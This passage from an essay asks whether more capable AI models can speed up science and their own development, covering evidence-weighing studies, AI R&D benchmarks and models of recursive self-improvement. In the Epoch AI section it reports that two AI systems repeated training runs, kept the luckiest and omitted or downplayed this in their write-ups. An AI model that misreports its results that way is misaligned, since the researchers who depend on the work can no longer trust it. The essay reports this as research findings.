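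Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that eminent scientists used their control over grants or journals to keep others out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge them. After an eminent scientist died, collaborators who remained in powerful positions could still discourage newcomers.

These findings only partly support Planck. Highly cited papers are not necessarily correct, and the study does not show that the eminent scientists' theories were wrong. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas, and they warn against applying their own results to fields that are organised differently. The effect is also moderate, because most work in these subfields carried on as before.

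The study suggests that some promising research goes undone for years even when the knowledge it requires already exists. A successor AI has no career to protect, so its operators could send it into a subfield that human outsiders avoid. But they could send its predecessor too, and people would still decide whether to publish, fund and believe the work.

### How rival theories can help

Science might be slower without rival theories, though so far they have looked like a source of delay. In *Strong Inference* (1964), the biophysicist John Platt argued that molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing much faster than other fields because their researchers routinely listed several possible explanations, ran an experiment whose possible outcomes would each rule out at least one, and repeated the process with the explanations that survived. Platt also thought that a scientist with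 only one hypothesis becomes attached to it.

The trials calculation supports part of his argument. Whether an experiment is informative depends on what a rival theory predicts, so a researcher without one cannot tell a strong test from a weak one. If a treatment succeeds 60 percent of the time, the result appears to support a theory that predicted 60 percent, but it barely favors that theory over one that predicted 59 percent.

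Platt's method works best when the auxiliary assumptions are not in doubt. The consciousness collaboration followed it closely, designing an experiment to distinguish between two rival theories. The experiment ruled out neither, because supporters could question the measurements or revise the details of their theory.

Rival theories also protect a community from settling too early. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with computer simulations in papers published in 2007 and 2010, using the ulcer case as an example. His simulated scientists choose between an established treatment and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each scientist tests whichever treatment seems better, shares the results with their contacts, and updates their beliefs. When everyone sees everyone's results, a run of unlucky results can lead the whole community to drop the new treatment. Nobody tests it again,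 so the mistake is never discovered. When scientists share results with only a few others, the community takes longer to agree but is more often right, because somebody usually keeps testing the unpopular option.

Suppose a new treatment is better than the old one and works 60 percent of the time, but a laboratory will drop it if fewer than half of ten trials succeed. That will happen by chance about 17 percent of the time. If ten laboratories all rely on the same ten trials, they will all drop the better treatment whenever that happens. If each laboratory instead runs its own ten trials and ignores the others' results, at least one will almost certainly keep it.

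However, if the ten laboratories pool all 100 trials before they decide, the chance of a mistake falls to about 2 percent. Communication is therefore harmful mainly when people decide on too little evidence. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor similarly found that less communication helps in Zollman's model only in a narrow range of conditions, with small communities, few trials and a small difference between the theories (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja later found that the result also depends on how the simulated scientists decide when to switch theories.

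The ulcer case roughly fits those conditions, because few people were looking for stomach bacteria and one large negative study was enough to discourage them. It doesn't follow that scientists in general should talk to each other less.

### Are many copies of a model independent judges?

An AI company can run thousands of copies of the same model, but polling them helps settle a dispute only if the copies make different mistakes. If 25 judges each have a 60 percent chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 85 percent of the time. That falls to 60 percent, no better than a single judge, if all 25 make the same mistakes.

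Real copies fall somewhere in between, because they share a corpus and training but produce partly random answers. If r is the correlation between the errors of any two copies, the average of n copies is only as reliable as this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies are worth about two independent judges, and no number of extra copies will improve on that.

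A successor would probably share many of these errors with its predecessor, because both learned from the same disputes and majority view. A corpus that ended in 1970 would contain many confident statements that acid causes ulcers and very few about bacteria, so a model trained to predict that text would favour acid. But the corpus would also contain the 1940 report of bacteria. A successor that reasoned better could give that report more weight than its rarity suggested, and so disagree with its predecessor.

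Copies also have an advantage over a human community. Human scientists choose their own topics, often with their careers in mind, whereas a company can assign a tenth of its copies to an unpopular theory and keep them there after some bad results. That would reduce the risk Zollman describes, because some copies would still be testing the theory. But the copies would not judge the results any better, and if the correct theory was not among those assigned, none of them would test it.

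### How well do models weigh evidence?

The most direct measurements so far come from *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers gave models hypotheses from three areas of biology: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to survive, and which genetic variants influence human traits. A typical hypothesis was that a given drug lowers a given gene's activity in a given cell type. The model saw up to sixteen results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant, and stated the probability that a direct test would support the hypothesis. Direct tests had supported exactly or very nearly half of the hypotheses, but the model did not see those results.

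The models could tell better hypotheses from worse ones. Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 would assign the supported one the higher probability about 75 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74 percent.

The probabilities that Opus 5 and Sol gave were poor. Igoe and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for supported, 0 for unsupported), so lower is better. Opus 5 scored 0.277 and Sol scored 0.288, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time.

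This is partly due to the models' starting assumptions. They tended to give probabilities that were too low, though leaning low is sensible in this kind of biology. In the drug data, for example, only about 9 percent of the original measurements showed a significant effect. When Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from 50 percent, the probabilities improved a little but the ranking got worse. A simple correction fitted to cases with known answers removed most of the error in the probabilities without changing the models, but researchers working on an open question have fewer such cases to fit it to.

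The models also reacted too strongly to single results. Igoe and colleagues measured each change of opinion in decibans. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, so the odds of 100 to 1 in the earlier example equal twenty decibans. For every model without special training, the changes were larger than the outcomes justified. The worst was Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose changes were about eight times too large when it answered without reasoning first. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that random variation between a model's answers makes the problem look worse than it is.

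Opus 5 reacted strongly to single results but learned little overall. After all sixteen results, it had moved towards the truth by only 1.39 decibans on average, equivalent to a probability rising from 50 to 58 percent.

Conflicting evidence also caused errors. A supporting result and a matching opposing result should have the same total effect whether they are shown together or separately. For Qwen3 without reasoning, the two totals differed by 7.54 decibans, nearly a sixfold difference in the odds. The order of the results also affected some models' answers, although reasoning before answering reduced the tendency to overweight early results.

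Expert biologists had ranked the types of evidence by relevance, and when the models departed from it, they often did so in the same direction. In the data on genetic variants, every model gave too much weight to indirect evidence about the same variant. This is only weak evidence against using several models as independent judges, because five of the seven models were versions of Qwen3 and the experts' ranking may itself be partly wrong.

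*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. If that pattern continues, a successor's agreement with its predecessor will be weak evidence that either is right.

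It is less clear whether newer models weigh evidence better, because Igoe and colleagues did not compare successive models from one company. Qwen3, released in 2025, ranked a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one about 70 percent of the time when it reasoned first. The much larger Opus 5, released in 2026, did so about 75 percent of the time. The improvement is modest, and the two models were trained on different corpora. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra might do better.

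Special training made a bigger difference. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3 on hypotheses with known outcomes to produce the Ibis0 models. The best version ranked the supported hypothesis higher 82 percent of the time and had a Brier score of 0.177, well ahead of both leading models. Reasoning before answering no longer helped after this training. A predecessor trained this way could therefore judge this kind of evidence better than a more capable successor without the training.

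That training did not carry over well to new subjects. When Igoe and colleagues trained a version on two of the three areas and tested it on the third, its probabilities were much more realistic than the untrained model's, but it was hardly any better at separating good hypotheses from bad ones. It needed examples with known outcomes from the third area to learn that, and such examples are scarce where scientists still disagree about the basic theory.

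## Does a better model speed up research on its own successor?

AI researchers can test an idea for a better model without cell cultures or patients. They write a program, run it, and measure what the trained model can do. Small tests can take minutes and the largest training runs take months, but all of them use the same limited supply of chips.

This makes AI research a special case for premise 4, the claim that greater intelligence does not speed up experiments or get more out of them. A better programmer can rewrite a training program so that the same chips finish the same run in less time. An advantage here could also compound, because a successor that is good at AI research would help produce an even better one. Good described this kind of recursive self-improvement in 1965.

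### Tasks with a score

Anthropic tests successive Claude models on how much they can speed up a program that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

This result doesn't show that Anthropic can now train its own models 52 times as fast. The test program evidently left a lot of room for improvement, while engineers have already worked hard on the code for real training runs. Progress on this task is also unusually easy to measure, since the model can time each new version and keep the fastest. As with the mathematics tests, a later knowledge cutoff or more practice could explain part of the difference.

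Agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) have also beaten people on a scored research problem. Anthropic had agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model has to learn from a weaker one. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days and cost about $18,000. Part of their lead came from working longer, since the agents worked 800 hours in total and two people working eight-hour days for a week would work about 112.

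In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) argues that AI systems now code well enough to automate a major part of AI research and speed up everyone who works on it. Test scores support him on coding. But much of AI research is deciding what to try and judging whether it worked, which a program can't easily score.

### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this part of the work with "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, so it could not look up the answer. They then asked the researchers who wrote the paper, and who had spent months on the question, to grade the result.

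They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, additional credits for GPUs (the chips that train AI models), and web access.

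The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The human authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They complained of badly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and prose nearly impossible to understand.

The agents' early hypotheses resembled the authors' own, so a lack of ideas was not the main problem. But the agents dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other tried a few signals from inside its model, which failed, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

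R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235, so lack of money was not the problem either. More computing power would probably not have fixed these papers, because the agents did not use what they had. They lacked judgment, which a smarter successor might supply.

AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human authors later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use them to train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so their rejection doesn't show whether the AI reviewers would have accepted a good one.

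Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result does not depend on a single model. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the researchers acknowledge that they are known for their position on recursive self-improvement, and say they recruited some collaborators who did not share it.

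Epoch AI tested AI systems on a question with a numerical answer but no known way to reach it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a post-training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither system had internet access or had seen the paper on that method. Each could use 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running a single GPU for about four months.

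On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. Its method also made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of training time, Sol's share fell to 15 percent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both systems nevertheless overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest ones. If chance alone typically moves a score up or down by a point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average even if the method is useless. The transcripts show that both systems recognised the problem, but Sol's write-up left out the repeated runs and Fable 5's barely mentioned them. Anyone who used this research would have to check all of it, which would use up some of the time the agents had saved.

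Epoch AI also tried the next models from both companies, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra had the highest score, but its corpus probably included the paper, and it based its method on a partial reconstruction of the published one. This advantage comes from a later knowledge cutoff, not from better reasoning about shared knowledge. Even so, Astra did not match the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. The systems also had difficulty carrying out the right idea once they knew it.

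Owen and Bye think recent models would do far better on their test than models from a year earlier. But their test covers only one invention, and none of these results shows how quickly the remaining weaknesses will disappear.

### A model of the feedback

How fast progress becomes if they do disappear depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Economists and AI researchers often describe this with a simple equation:

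Rate of change of A = kA^r

Here A is some measure of an AI system's capability, k sets the overall pace, and r says how strongly present capability affects further progress. Doubling A multiplies the rate of change by 2^r. Suppose that A starts at 1 and initially grows by half a unit per year:

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 years | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
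| 3 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 years | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |

When r is below 1, better systems still help, but the percentage gain shrinks each year. When r is exactly 1, capability grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. When r is above 1, the percentage gain keeps rising, and the equation makes A infinite after a finite time, which is four years in this example. For a real system, the equation would stop being accurate before A became infinite, possibly after an enormous rise.

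The three columns are hard to tell apart in the first year, so finding out which one describes AI takes either several years of good measurements or a reason to expect a particular value of r.

Economists have a way to include the fact that ideas get harder to find. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, the rate of progress also depends on the number of researchers, L:

Rate of change of A = δL^λA^(1 − β)

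The constant δ measures how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and let A stand for how efficiently they use computing power. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. With the number of chips fixed, this adds λ to the exponent:

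r = 1 + λ − β

Whenever λ is greater than β, r is above 1 and the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4, r is 1.3 and progress accelerates sharply. If β is 1 instead, r is 0.7 and each year's percentage gain is smaller than the last.

Computer chips show how much these numbers matter. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling chip density took over 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Density had doubled about 21 times in between, so each doubling required about 15 percent more researchers than the one before. That growth is hard to sustain with human researchers, but a workforce that doubles with every doubling in efficiency would grow much faster than required.

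The technology writer Ramez Naam argued the opposite in his 2014 essay *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*. Intel's engineers had long used powerful computers to design more powerful ones, he wrote, and no explosion followed. His example shows that a feedback loop alone is not enough to cause one. But Intel's engineers did not get smarter or more numerous each time the chips improved, as AI systems doing research might.

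In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that people who predict explosive growth have given little evidence for the growth they assume. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that any one bottleneck can delay the whole process, and that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear gains in performance, for example at chess.

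The chess example is weaker than it looks. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that the same progress is therefore linear in rating points and exponential in odds. But this doesn't provide the evidence that Thorstad asks for, because there is no agreed measure of intelligence from which to estimate r. The model with AI researchers avoids this difficulty by using their efficiency instead, but it describes a growing number of equally able researchers, while the question about a successor is mainly whether it is more able.

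### How long does one round take?

Ord also argues that the usual equation leaves out an important delay, the time it takes to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls this the generation time. The equation instead treats improvement as continuous, as if a system became a better researcher at every instant.

If every round takes at least a month, for example, at most twelve rounds fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability at the end of the year is finite, however large the gains were. Capability can grow without limit by a definite date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before then.

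Ord proves that capability goes to infinity by a definite date if and only if the total length of the rounds is finite and the improvements together have no upper limit. Rounds can keep getting shorter without meeting the first condition. If they last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, whereas an infinite series of rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on takes only two years. The size of each improvement hardly matters, since even small, shrinking gains can be enough.

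In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI systems doing the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling in speed takes two years, the AI researchers then run twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months. If the pattern continued, the infinite series of doublings would take four years in total.

Training runs make this very unlikely for AI. Ord estimates that designing better pretraining takes months. A system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but the gains would soon run out if the model itself never changed. Ord expects some improvements to take decades, such as developing a replacement for the machines that print today's most advanced chips.

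Developers can shorten a training run by spreading it over more chips or by finding more efficient methods. But the extra chips have to come from other experiments, and a method that halves the training time does so only once. Developers also tend to use the computing power they save to train larger models, which keeps the runs long.

A lower limit on the generation time still leaves room for very fast progress. If each round took six months and made AI systems 20 percent more capable, they would improve by 44 percent a year. If better systems shortened the round to one month and the gain per round stayed the same, capability would grow almost ninefold in a year. Ord expects a roughly similar pattern, in which growth speeds up while rounds get shorter, continues at a high constant rate once they can get no shorter, and finally levels off. He notes that even running today's progress ten times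 as fast would fit ten years of it into one.

Ord explains the final levelling off partly by the sceptics' argument about missing knowledge. He writes that even a perfect reasoner would need experiments, and that the available training data lack much of the information some skills require.

### Can research labour replace computing power?

The equation for r also assumes that AI researchers can keep making progress with a fixed number of chips. This is the most disputed assumption in the argument. A thousand AI researchers with good ideas might each need a cluster of GPUs to test them.

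Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson defend the assumption in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. This number corresponds to λ/β in Jones's model, so it is above 1 exactly when r is. In a later paper with Tom Houlden, Davidson guessed that it is about 1.2 but considered anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible, a range that includes both a rapid fizzle and an explosion.

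Eth and Davidson argue that computing power limits research less than it seems, because more efficient software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Good researchers can also test ideas on smaller models, stop hopeless runs early, and waste fewer runs on bugs. Choosing experiments better brings the same savings in other sciences. Their estimate may credit research effort with some progress that came from additional chips, because the numbers of researchers and chips grew together in the past.

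Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra chips. At 1 or above, enough researchers could raise output as far as we like. The following figures are for a common formula in which researchers and chips start out equally important. They show what happens to the pace of research if the number of researchers rises a hundredfold and the number of chips stays the same:

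| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 100 times the researchers | Pace with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.6 | 36 | no limit |

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from a decade of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they counted a company's total computing power for research, they found an elasticity of about 2.6. When they instead assumed that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the leading models of its time, and so needs more computing power as models grow, they found an elasticity of about zero for the same companies.

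These estimates are at opposite ends of the table, and there is too little data to tell which is right. The data cover only four companies over ten years, and in that time no company's ratio of researchers to chips rose a hundredfold. The disagreement is over whether discoveries made with small models hold for large ones. Only some do, and a researcher would need fewer large runs if they could predict which. A smarter successor might therefore raise the elasticity itself, though nobody has measured this.

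OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) asked the company's researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. If both answers describe the same value, losing a given share of computing power would hurt more than losing the same share of staff. These survey answers are only a rough indication of what the researchers are short of now, and they don't show what the balance would be at a company with a hundred times as much research labour.

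Computing power could also matter more as agents take over other work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI linked the rise to its coding agents and to more computing power, so the rise does not show that agents can substitute for computing power.

### Has AI research sped up so far?

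The most direct evidence would be faster progress traceable to AI assistance. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, explains why tracing it is difficult. Human researchers and extra computing power also improve AI systems, so estimating the contribution of AI assistance requires estimating theirs first. Companies are also more likely to report successes than failures. The measurements lag too, because an improvement in research methods only becomes visible once a finished model contains it.

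Anthropic has looked for such a speed-up in its own progress and found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. A smaller speed-up would be consistent with this finding.

In newer OpenAI figures, published on 18 November 2026, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 percent to 35 percent. Results varied widely by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over. The newer models may therefore have improved by more or less than the figures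 suggest.

By October, each researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* reports that work on experimental tools now takes one day instead of several. It adds that more research activity does not by itself show that progress is faster, and that agents often make mistakes that people have to correct.

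The pace of progress in the models themselves has changed much less. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives results from OpenAI's own version of an Epoch AI index that combines many capability tests. On that version, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's figure is 14 points a year since late 2024. Some of the roughly 17 percent difference may come from the different versions of the index and the different periods. The difference is far smaller than the elevenfold rise in agents' working hours, although most of that rise is too recent to have affected many finished models.

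OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two models had come from. The pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers in charge of post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.
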